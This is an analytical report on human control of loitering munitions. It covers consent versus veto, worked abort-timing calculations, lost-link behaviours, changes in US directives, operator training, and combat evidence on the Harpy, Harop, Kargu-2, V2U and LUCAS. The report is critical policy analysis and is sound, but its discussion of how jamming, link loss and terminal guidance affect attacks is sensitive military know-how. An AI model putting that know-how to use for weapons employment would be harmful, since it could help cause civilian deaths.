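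People can control an attack by consent, where it does not begin until someone approves it, or by veto, where it goes ahead unless someone rejects it.

The difference between requiring an operator's consent and relying on a veto matters most when the operator doesn't respond. Suppose distraction, a frozen screen or jamming prevents a response in 5 of 100 attacks. If the munition needs consent, the unit loses those five opportunities, whereas under a veto the munition carries out all five attacks without anyone's active approval. Units reportedly require consent when using the Altius drone, although its "on the loop" marketing suggests a veto.

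With many loitering munitions, the operator approves a target and can then veto the attack during the dive. How useful that veto is depends on when the munition locks on, meaning that its software fixes on an object and can steer toward it without help. Before lock-on, calling off an attack is easy because the munition keeps circling. During the dive, an abort order has to reach the munition and override its guidance in time for it to pull out before impact.

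### Who decides in four designs

The table shows who normally makes each decision. A unit's orders may also require the operator to get a commander's approval before attacking.

| Decision | Harpy | Harop | Switchblade | Drone with automatic terminal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | Commander | Commander | Commander | Commander |
| Search area | Planner, before launch | Planner; operator can change it in flight | Operator | Operator |
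| Target selection | Munition | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Confirmation | Nobody | Operator, on video | Operator, on video | Operator, before lock-on |
| Commitment to the dive | Munition | Operator | Operator | Operator, by locking on |
| Abort by a person | None publicly known | While the link holds | While the link holds | Before lock-on; afterwards only if the link and software allow it |

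Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes the Harpy to destroy air defence radars. IAI's *MSL HARPY NG Brochure* (2025) describes it as "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget". IAI also advertises that crews can launch it without knowing where the target is. The officer who permits such a launch therefore approves an area, a period and a kind of signal, not a particular radar. Under the US definitions, a type of radar is not a specific target group, so the Harpy counts as an autonomous weapon.

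The Harpy reportedly goes back to circling if the radar it is attacking switches off. No person on the attacking side makes that decision, so it is not human abort control. A seeker that homes on radio signals also cannot detect a bus parked beside the antenna.

IAI developed the Harop from the Harpy and added a camera that sends video to an operator, who picks the target and orders the dive. The company has long advertised that the operator can break off the dive and try again.

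The smaller Mini Harpy combines the two approaches. It can lock on to radars like the Harpy and has the Harop's operator-guided camera, according to Janes' *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition*. IAI's *MSL Mini HARPY Brochure* (2025) lists both "automatic search and engagement" and "abort and re-attack capabilities". IAI offers a choice between an operator in the loop and fully autonomous operation. Because the munition can fly for at least 80 minutes, the last human decision in autonomous mode could come more than an hour before the strike. An outsider who sees the strike cannot tell from the aircraft alone whether a person chose the target.

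The Switchblade is a family of tube-launched munitions made by the US company AeroVironment. The operator picks a target on a video feed, and AeroVironment advertises a "wave-off" that lets the operator break off an attack and start another. Just Security reports that earlier versions of the larger Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target after losing the link to the operator, and that operators gave up control only for the final dive. This may mean that the operator stops steering at that point but can still send a stop command. Otherwise, the wave-off is available only until the final dive.

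Terminal guidance is automatic steering over the last stretch of an attack. It lets a drone reach its target even if jamming or hills cut the link to the operator. The operator locks on when the drone is perhaps several hundred metres from the target, and the software follows the target's appearance in the camera image. If a truck passes in front of a tank, the lock may shift to the truck. The drone would still count as semi-autonomous, even though it would hit something the operator did not choose.

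### Whether a munition needs an abort control

By the Department of Defense's definitions, a munition can count as semi-autonomous without a wave-off, as long as an operator selects the target.

Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that people can exercise the necessary judgment before launch. In his hypothetical example, a commander authorizes the use of force and an operator launches a missile with AI targeting during an air battle. Communications do not work, so nobody can overrule the missile after launch. Horowitz compares this to the radar-guided missiles already in service. He also objects to the term "loop" because it implies continuous oversight, which many existing weapons lack.

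The comparison is fair for a missile that flies for a minute, but weaker for a loitering munition. A bus travelling at 15 m/s covers 900 metres in one minute and 72 km in 80 minutes. A commander's knowledge at launch is therefore a much poorer guide to who will be near the target when a loitering munition strikes. Horowitz accepts that autonomous weapons are easier to justify in uncluttered surroundings, as when attacking ships or aircraft, but most ground targets are not in such surroundings.

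His example is also hard to reconcile with one of the Pentagon's AI principles, which calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". A missile that nobody can recall after launch meets this principle only if withdrawing the remaining missiles from service counts as deactivation.

### The last moment for an abort

An abort order takes time to send and carry out, so there is a point in every dive after which it comes too late:

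last abort distance = speed × (link delay + reaction time) + distance needed to turn away

Suppose a munition dives at 45 m/s, or about 100 miles an hour. The link delay totals 0.5 seconds for the video coming down and the command going up. The operator needs 2 seconds to notice a problem and press the abort control, and the munition needs 50 metres to turn away. These figures do not describe any particular weapon.

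45 × (0.5 + 2) + 50 = 162.5 metres

The last chance to abort therefore comes about 160 metres from the target, 3.6 seconds before impact. If a child steps into view when the munition is 200 metres away, an abort works with less than a second to spare, but at 150 metres it fails. A car moving at 15 m/s covers 54 metres in those 3.6 seconds, so a car that seemed well clear of the target can be beside it at impact.

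The operator's view also becomes clearer as the munition approaches, but the clearest images arrive too late to act on. An object looks four times as wide from 40 metres as from 160.

| Case | Speed | Delay plus reaction | Distance to turn | Last abort distance | Time before impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base case | 45 m/s | 2.5 s | 50 m | 160 m | 3.6 s |
| Operator reacts in 1 second | 45 m/s | 1.5 s | 50 m | 120 m | 2.6 s |
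| Link delay of 2 seconds | 45 m/s | 4 s | 50 m | 230 m | 5.1 s |
| Faster munition | 100 m/s | 2.5 s | 250 m | 500 m | 5.0 s |

A faster munition travels farther while the operator reacts and needs more room to pull out of the dive. For the same force on the airframe, the pull-out distance grows with the square of the speed, from 50 metres for the slower munition to about 250 for the faster one. If both start their dives 600 metres from the target, the operator of the slower munition has almost 10 seconds in which an abort would work, while the operator of the faster one has 1 second. Designers still have reasons to prefer speed, since a fast munition is harder to shoot down and gives the target less time to move.

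Low altitude can shorten the window further. As the munition descends, a ridge or a row of buildings may block the radio signal, and the abort order then has to arrive before that happens:

last abort distance = speed × (link delay + reaction time) + the distance to turn or the distance at which the link fails, whichever is greater

Suppose a ridge blocks the link whenever the munition is below 150 metres, and the munition dives at 30 degrees. The link then fails 300 metres from the target (150 ÷ sin 30°). At 45 m/s, the last abort distance rises from about 160 metres to 410, or 9 seconds before impact. In a 60-degree dive, it would be about 290 metres, because the munition stays above 150 metres until it is closer to the target. A second drone relaying the signal from higher up could restore most of the lost time.

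### What the munition does when the link fails

Engineers have to decide in advance what a munition will do without its operator.

| Behaviour | Advantage | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Continue to the locked target | Jamming does not save the target | Nobody can stop the attack if civilians appear |
| Return to loiter | The link may recover | The battery may run out first, and jamming defeats the attack |
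| Self-destruct | The enemy captures nothing, and no stray attack follows | The blast and debris may hurt people below |
| Search alone | The munition can still find targets under jamming | It may attack something no person has seen |

If the munition continues to a locked target, the operator can no longer veto the attack and the weapon becomes fire-and-forget. If it searches for a target on its own, it changes from a semi-autonomous weapon to an autonomous one in mid-flight.

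Janes reports that the Rotem Alpha, a four-rotor munition with an hour's flying time, can land and watch for a target for up to 24 hours, and that crews can recover it if it does not attack. However, a munition on the ground is more likely to lose a line-of-sight link.

Whether a munition should continue its dive or break off when the link fails depends on how often operators would have aborted the attack. Suppose the link fails in 300 dives, and operators would have aborted 2 percent of them. If the munitions continue, they carry out 6 attacks that operators would have aborted. If they break off, they avoid those 6 but also abandon 294 attacks that operators would have let proceed. In a crowded town, where operators might have aborted 20 percent, the figures would be 60 and 240.

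A commander could therefore reasonably let munitions continue against tanks in open country and make them break off in a town, provided the unit can change the setting for each mission. Breaking off also has a tactical drawback, because an enemy who learns that jamming stops an attack will jam more.

The right response to a lost link also depends on the stage of the attack. In the base case, losing the link within the last 160 metres makes no difference, because an abort would have come too late. Before lock-on, no person has chosen a target, so the munition should loiter and, if the link does not return, destroy itself over a place the crew picked beforehand. The right response is hardest to decide after lock-on, while an abort could still work.

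### Lost links in US policy

From 2012 until 2023, the US Department of Defense required semi-autonomous weapons "onboard or integrated with unmanned platforms" to be designed so that, when communications were degraded or lost, they could engage only targets or groups that an authorized operator had already selected. The 2023 directive has no such clause and mentions "communications degradation" only in a list of causes of failure.

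Less changed in practice than this suggests. The 2012 rule was part of the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, so a service could apparently still seek senior approval for a drone outside the rule. Under the 2023 text, a drone meant to search alone after losing its link has an autonomous mode and also needs senior review. Any weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the intended limits must still break off or get operator input, and a munition without a link can only break off.

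The change removed a design requirement. Under the old wording, engineers had to make sure that a drone would not pick a new target if it lost contact with its operator. The exemption now depends on whether anyone intends the drone to do so.

Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 directive. His *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) annotates the changes he considered most significant and does not flag this one. He pointed out that the new limit on geographic area prevents the department from fielding autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and space. He also noted that testing and training must now "provide sufficient confidence" that weapons work as required, a softer standard than the old "ensure".

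Human Rights Watch objected that the department had removed several references to "control", including one to losing control of a weapon to unauthorized parties. An unnamed defence official replied that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment. The 2023 text still requires protection against interference by unauthorized parties. The distinction between control and judgment matters when a link fails, because an operator who locked on to a truck exercised judgment but no longer has control.

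The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, a bill Adam Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate in June, would restore the rule in a wider form.

| | 2012 directive | 2023 directive | Schiff bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Semi-autonomous weapons on or integrated with an uncrewed platform | No specific clause | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that are, or are part of, an uncrewed platform |
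| What the weapon may not attack after losing the link | Targets or groups the operator had not selected | No specific clause | The same, plus classes and types of target the operator had not selected |
| Continuing to a selected target | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The bill's wording settles whether the rule applies to loitering munitions. Under the 2012 text, someone could argue that a loitering munition was not "onboard" anything, because it is both an aircraft and a warhead.

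The bill is less clear about a munition like the Harpy. If an operator selects a type of radar before launch, a manufacturer could argue that the munition may attack any radar of that type after losing its link, although the ban on attacking unselected individual targets suggests otherwise. The clause on lost communications may not apply at all to a munition that flies without a link from the start.

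None of the three texts requires a munition to break off an attack on a selected target when the link fails. The reported behaviour of the Switchblade 600 would therefore satisfy their provisions on lost links. The rewrite that the White House ordered could add such a requirement.

### Who approves the strike

Public documents from the United States, Britain and Israel do not appear to name a rank or level of command that must approve loitering munition strikes. Commanders usually settle this in the rules of engagement and orders for a particular operation, and most of those are secret.

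Some pressures favor moving authorization to lower levels of command. In July 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for every squad to have cheap, expendable drones by the end of fiscal year 2026. A US infantry battalion has about 27 rifle squads. If each squad requested one attack an hour and each approval took five minutes, approvals would take 135 minutes of officer time every hour. The battalion would have to divide the work among several officers or let company and platoon leaders decide.

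Seeking approval from a higher level of command is more practical with loitering munitions than in air defence because there is more time to decide. If a munition can fly for 40 minutes, waiting five minutes for a decision uses an eighth of its flight time, whereas a ship's crew may have 13 seconds to respond to a supersonic missile.

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, but does not specify who should be involved. The best public evidence on Israeli approval procedures concerns missiles fired from drones, not loitering munitions. After such missiles killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in Gaza in April 2024, the Israeli military dismissed a brigade's chief of staff and its fire support commander. The dismissals suggest that brigade staff had a large part in approving the strikes,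 but the procedure for loitering munitions may differ.

Schiff's U.S. Senate bill would make a "designated commander" accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, defined as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with operational or administrative authority over the weapon. Read literally, this definition could make a general answerable for an attack launched by a squad thousands of kilometres away, which the general did not know about or have time to stop. It would be fairer to hold the officer who approved the strike accountable for that decision, and the general for the rules, the training and the choice to delegate.

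### Training and certifying operators

The Pentagon requires each service to certify its operators of semi-autonomous as well as autonomous munitions. Little is public about how the services do this for loitering munitions. In April 2022, Pentagon spokesman John Kirby said that a person could learn to use the Switchblade in about two days. That may be enough to learn the controls, but it leaves little time to practise recognizing vehicles from above or deciding when to wave off an attack.

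More formal qualifications are starting to appear. In late 2025, the US Marine Corps announced pilot courses with separate certificates for attack drone operators, instructors and leaders. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a November 30 memo set a December 4 deadline for directing the services on career fields and ratings for robotics. A dedicated career field could keep experienced operators in the job, which the Army has struggled to do with Patriot crews.

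Britain and Israel do not appear to publish a pass mark or renewal period for loitering munition operators. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether a certified operator in any of the three countries has ever had to abort a simulated attack.

Evaluators could test this cheaply with simulated video in which a civilian appears when the munition is at different distances from the target. In the base case, an operator has 1.9 seconds to spare if the civilian appears when the munition is 250 metres away, and none at 160 metres. Some dives should contain no civilian. In others, the link should fail so that evaluators can check whether the operator knows what the munition will do next.

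Schiff's bill would have operators and commanders review training and procedures every quarter, whereas the current directive requires only "periodic" review. Quarterly review makes sense for these weapons because a software update can change what a munition does when it loses its link. An operator trained on the old version may then expect the munition to break off an attack that it will continue.

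## Evidence from loitering munitions in combat

A brochure that lists an abort control does not prove that anyone uses it in war. To judge human control over a particular attack, an investigator needs to know who chose the target, when they approved the attack and whether they could still stop it. Public accounts of recent wars rarely include all of this, and writers often infer the rest from a drone's hardware or from what it hit.

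### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2, made by the Turkish company STM, is a four-rotor drone that weighs about 7 kg and can fly for 30 minutes. In 2020 Turkey was supporting Libya's Government of National Accord against the forces of Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) wrote that larger armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's convoys and retreating troops. It said the autonomous systems were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

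Many news organizations presented this as the first time a drone had attacked soldiers on its own, which is more than the Panel claimed. The Panel gave no date, place or victim for any Kargu-2 strike, and no footnote for the sentence about data connectivity. Its phrase "significant casualties" refers to Haftar's air defence systems. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the Panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone. Because the Panel was monitoring an arms embargo, it had to establish that the drone had reached Libya but did not need to establish who had authorized each attack.

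The drone could have attacked without a data link if an operator had entered the coordinates of a parked vehicle, or had locked on to a truck before the link failed. It could also have searched an area and attacked whatever its software identified as a target, and only this would make it an autonomous weapon under the US definitions. The Panel's phrase "fire, forget and find" suggests a search, but the Panel published no evidence of one. In a 2018 video, STM advertised "fire-and-forget through entry of the target coordinates", which involves no search.

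STM's chief executive denied that the drone attacks autonomously. According to the EurAsian Times, he said that an operator has to press a button and can cancel at any time before the attack. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, as saying that Turkey could field the capability "technologically" but that its forces never engage a target they have not fully identified. Both men had an interest in the denial, and they described normal design and policy but did not cite records from Libya.

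Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, found that STM stopped calling the Kargu-2 "autonomous" after the Panel's report. They think STM changed only its description of the drone. The evidence supports the drone's presence in Libya and probably its use there, but it is unknown whether the drone ever selected a target itself.

The Panel also lists an Israeli-made Harpy, identified in April 2020, among the weapons supplied to the same side. The Harpy is a much clearer example of an autonomous weapon, but the Panel does not name it in its account of the offensive, and the press largely ignored it.

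### The Harop in Nagorno-Karabakh

Azerbaijan used the Harop against Armenian forces in April 2016 and in the 44-day war of autumn 2020. In 2016, Armenian officials said a Harop hit a bus carrying volunteers to the front and killed seven people. The Harop sends video to an operator who picks the target, so the operator probably saw the bus before the strike. The strike may not have been a mistake, since volunteers on their way to fight may be lawful targets. It is not publicly known what the operator thought the bus was or who approved the strike.

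Azerbaijan's defence ministry released many videos of drone strikes in 2020. Video from a munition's own camera is consistent with an operator watching the attack, but it doesn't identify who approved the attack or show whether an abort order would still have worked. The ministry also had no reason to publish attacks that operators had called off. Operators most likely chose the Harops' targets, because the weapon normally works that way, but this is an inference from its design rather than a finding from records of the war.

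### How crews in Ukraine and Russia authorize strikes

More is known about first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers into a target using live video from the drone's camera. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike involves three to six people. Each drone has a pilot, another operator watches the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the payload, and a commander decides whether to engage.

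The six people do not each provide an independent check on the target, since the engineer has no say in it and the pilot and commander may be watching the same video. Ukraine's battlefield software, Delta, may help because it combines live video with friend-or-foe identification and reports from other sensors, so the commander may know something the pilot does not. CSIS's description does not specify whether the commander approves a strike on a particular vehicle or a whole mission. The difference matters most for drones with automatic terminal guidance, because it may be impossible to stop the attack after lock-on.

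CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that Ukrainian systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely by themselves. It also estimates that automatic navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. A hit means that the drone reached the target the pilot chose, whether or not the choice was correct. The estimate does not include a rate of wrong targets or aborted attacks. Suppose pilots lock on to the wrong object in 20 of 1,000 attacks. Drones would strike 3 of those objects at a hit rate of 15 percent and 15 at a hit rate of 75 percent. The ratio of wrong hits to right ones would stay the same, but a wrong choice of target would be five times as likely to result in a strike.

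Russia's Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, shows how common this type of guidance has become. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, the operator locks on to a target, and the software then follows a moving object that stands out from its background without recognizing what it is. The drone continues the attack if the link fails. Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s in September 2025. If a fifth of them had lost their links after lock-on, operators would have been unable to call off about 440 attacks that month.

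Automatic guidance on a drone doesn't prove that the crew used it. An operator of the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, told an interviewer about an AI feature that "takes over and does the job" in the final approach. But Ukrainian specialists who studied video of a Lancet attacking a naval drone told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a person's steering. Their judgment is informed, but a flight path is also weak evidence, because good software might fly much as a pilot does.

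### Whether Russia's V2U chooses its own targets

*Defining Autonomy* calls Russia's V2U "fully autonomous" but states in the same passage that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy", meaning autonomy aboard the drone. The two statements are compatible if end-to-end autonomy is the stricter standard. CSIS describes end-to-end autonomy as giving a system a goal and letting it plan the route, navigate without GPS, identify a target and choose how to strike. A drone that follows a planned route and attacks a vehicle it detects on the way would not meet that standard. It would still be an autonomous weapon under the US definition, because it selects the target itself.

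Evidence of the V2U's autonomy comes from captured drones. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate announced in June 2025 that the drone's key feature was its ability to "autonomously search for and select targets" (quoted in Hubina, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*, 2025). But the directorate also found that an operator could fly it manually over the mobile phone network, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The drone carried a SIM card from a Ukrainian provider.

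| Finding | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A powerful Nvidia computer module and object-detection software | The drone can detect vehicles and people in its own video | Whether it may attack them without approval |
| Mobile network modems in drones intercepted in June and July 2025 | An operator could take control where there was coverage | How often operators did so |
| No modem or other external link in drones recovered in October and November 2025 | Nobody could call off an attack after launch | Whether someone had chosen the target before launch |
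| Coloured wings and flight in formation | The drones may recognize one another by sight | Who or what chose the target |

The missing modems are the strongest evidence because an operator could not have vetoed an attack without a communications link. A drone without a link that attacks a moving vehicle must have found it by itself, but one that hits a building could have flown to a location someone chose on a map.

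The best-known V2U attack took place in May 2025 at Velykyi Burluk, a settlement in Ukraine's Kharkiv region. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian drone expert who works closely with the military, reported that seven V2Us detected vehicles near a postal depot and people at a market, formed a circle and dived. CSIS treats the attack as evidence that the drones chose their own targets, and says they had left a planned mission to do so. Long War Journal more cautiously suggests that the software may have been unable to distinguish civilian vehicles from military ones, or that its developers may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers often use them.

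An operator could also have picked the targets, either by steering the drones or by sending them to the depot's coordinates. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted over the following two months still had modems, so those used in May probably had them too. The published accounts contain no flight log or control signal that would show whether a person picked the targets, and it is unclear how anyone outside the Russian unit knew the original mission.

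CSIS's longer study concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. The drones recovered in late 2025 support that assessment, but for the attack in May, the evidence shows only that the drones may have been able to choose targets. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* was sceptical of both sides' AI drones, but it was published on June 2, 2025, months before Ukraine recovered V2Us without modems.

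### What Bode and Watts infer from 24 munitions

Bode and Watts catalogued 24 loitering munitions from companies in ten states to look for a pattern across them. They used manufacturers' brochures, government statements, press reports, other catalogues and social media, and added case studies of Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine. They published the study with Article 36, a group that campaigns for regulation of these weapons.

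All 24 munitions appear to have some automatic navigation. Manufacturers advertise most of them as having a human in the loop, and a majority reportedly have an abort control. At least eight reportedly have software that recognizes targets or objects, and 14 can carry fragmentation warheads for use against people.

Bode and Watts argue that automation "already appears to have reduced the quality of control" over particular attacks. They say that as munitions fly farther and for longer, the people who launch them know less about where, when and against whom force will be used. An operator's control may also be "more nominal than meaningful" when the operator approves a target that the software has suggested.

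A specification describes what a weapon could do but not how a unit uses it. Bode and Watts acknowledge that they cannot know whether armed forces use the capabilities in practice, because the rules of engagement are secret. They also warn that manufacturers exaggerate autonomy. Israel's Elbit Systems, for instance, calls its SkyStriker "fully autonomous" while explaining that it strikes "operator-designated targets".

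The history of the designs also complicates the claim that control is shrinking. The Harpy, one of the oldest munitions in the catalogue, gives people less control over each attack than most of the newer ones, which have cameras and abort controls. But the range of targets and places has clearly widened. The Harpy attacks radars, whereas manufacturers now sell small munitions for use against people in towns, where each decision is harder. The catalogue is therefore good evidence that operators face harder judgments than before, but it can't show that they exercise less control, because it doesn't measure how operators behaved at different times.

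### US one-way attack drones in the Iran war

A one-way attack drone flies to its target and explodes, and it may not loiter. The United States first used such drones in combat on February 28, 2026, at the start of its campaign against Iran. The drones, called LUCAS, are based on Iran's Shahed-136 and cost about $35,000 each. Task Force Scorpion Strike launched them from the ground, according to The War Zone's *U.S. Military Has Used Long-Range Kamikaze Drones In Combat*. Defense News' *US confirms first combat use of LUCAS one-way attack drone* (2026) reports that special operations personnel lead the squadron.

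That identifies the unit but not the person who approved the targets. The Central Command statement quoted by Task & Purpose announces the drones' first use in combat without explaining who chose the targets or whether anyone could recall a drone. Small Wars Journal's *U.S. Deploys One-Way-Attack Drone Force To The Middle East* (2025) calls LUCAS "largely autonomous", which may refer to navigation alone.

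LUCAS drones copy the airframe of the Shahed-136, which Bode and Watts left out of their catalogue partly because of doubts about whether it is a loitering munition. They cite analysts who believe that the Shahed-136 can't hit moving targets and flies to coordinates loaded before launch. If LUCAS drones flew to fixed coordinates in February, people chose every target, and the drones were semi-autonomous at most. But LUCAS drones can carry different equipment from the Shahed-136. Photographs released in December 2025 show some with a camera in the nose and a satellite antenna, which might let an operator redirect the drone or call off an attack.

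A drone that searches for its target can mistake a bus for a missile launcher. A drone sent to fixed coordinates can't make that kind of mistake, but it will hit whatever is there when it arrives, even if the intelligence was out of date. At 150 km/h, it needs four hours to reach a target 600 km away. The most useful safeguards for these drones are therefore to check the target data again before launch and, if the drone has a link, to look at the target again before impact.

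### Why the lack of recorded failures proves little

No inquiry into a loitering munition attack has produced a public record comparable to those on the *Vincennes* or the Patriot shootdowns. In those cases, the governments and families of the airline passengers or friendly aircrew who were killed demanded answers, and investigators had data tapes, wreckage or surviving crews to examine. A loitering munition usually explodes in territory its owner does not hold. The explosion may destroy any onboard data, and the people best placed to see a mistake are on the other side.

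We should therefore expect few published failures whether or not abort control works. If 100 munitions hit the wrong target in a war, and each mistake had a 1 percent chance of leading to a published investigation, there would be a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that no investigation appeared. Successful aborts are even less visible, because they leave no wreckage or casualties at the target.

Armed forces that use control stations could fill much of this gap from records they may already hold.

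| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Messages between crew and commander | Who approved the attack, and whether they approved a particular target or only a mission |
| Time-stamped video and operator commands | What the operator saw, when the munition locked on and whether anyone ordered an abort |
| Data link logs | Whether the abort order reached the munition in time |
| Software version and lost-link setting | What the munition would do without its operator |
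| A list of all launches, including aborted attacks | How often operators abort, and how often the munition obeys |

Videos of selected strikes can't replace these records. Ukrainian units, for example, upload video of successful strikes to a government scheme that awards points toward new equipment. The scheme must have collected an enormous archive, but it rewards hits, so crews have little reason to submit video of attacks that they called off or that struck the wrong vehicle.

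A random sample of attacks would be far more informative. If the video was clear enough to reveal mistakes and independent reviewers found no wrong target in 300 randomly chosen attacks, they could be about 95 percent confident that the true rate of wrong targets was below 1 percent (3 ÷ 300). To test abort control, they would need records of every attack in which an operator ordered an abort, including the distance to the target at that moment and the outcome.

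V2Us without a modem provide no operator's video to review. However, Ukraine has recovered software from some V2Us, and the drones carry a storage drive with images of the terrain. Publishing the mission files and the types of object the software is set to attack could show whether a Russian planner chose a place, a kind of target or neither.
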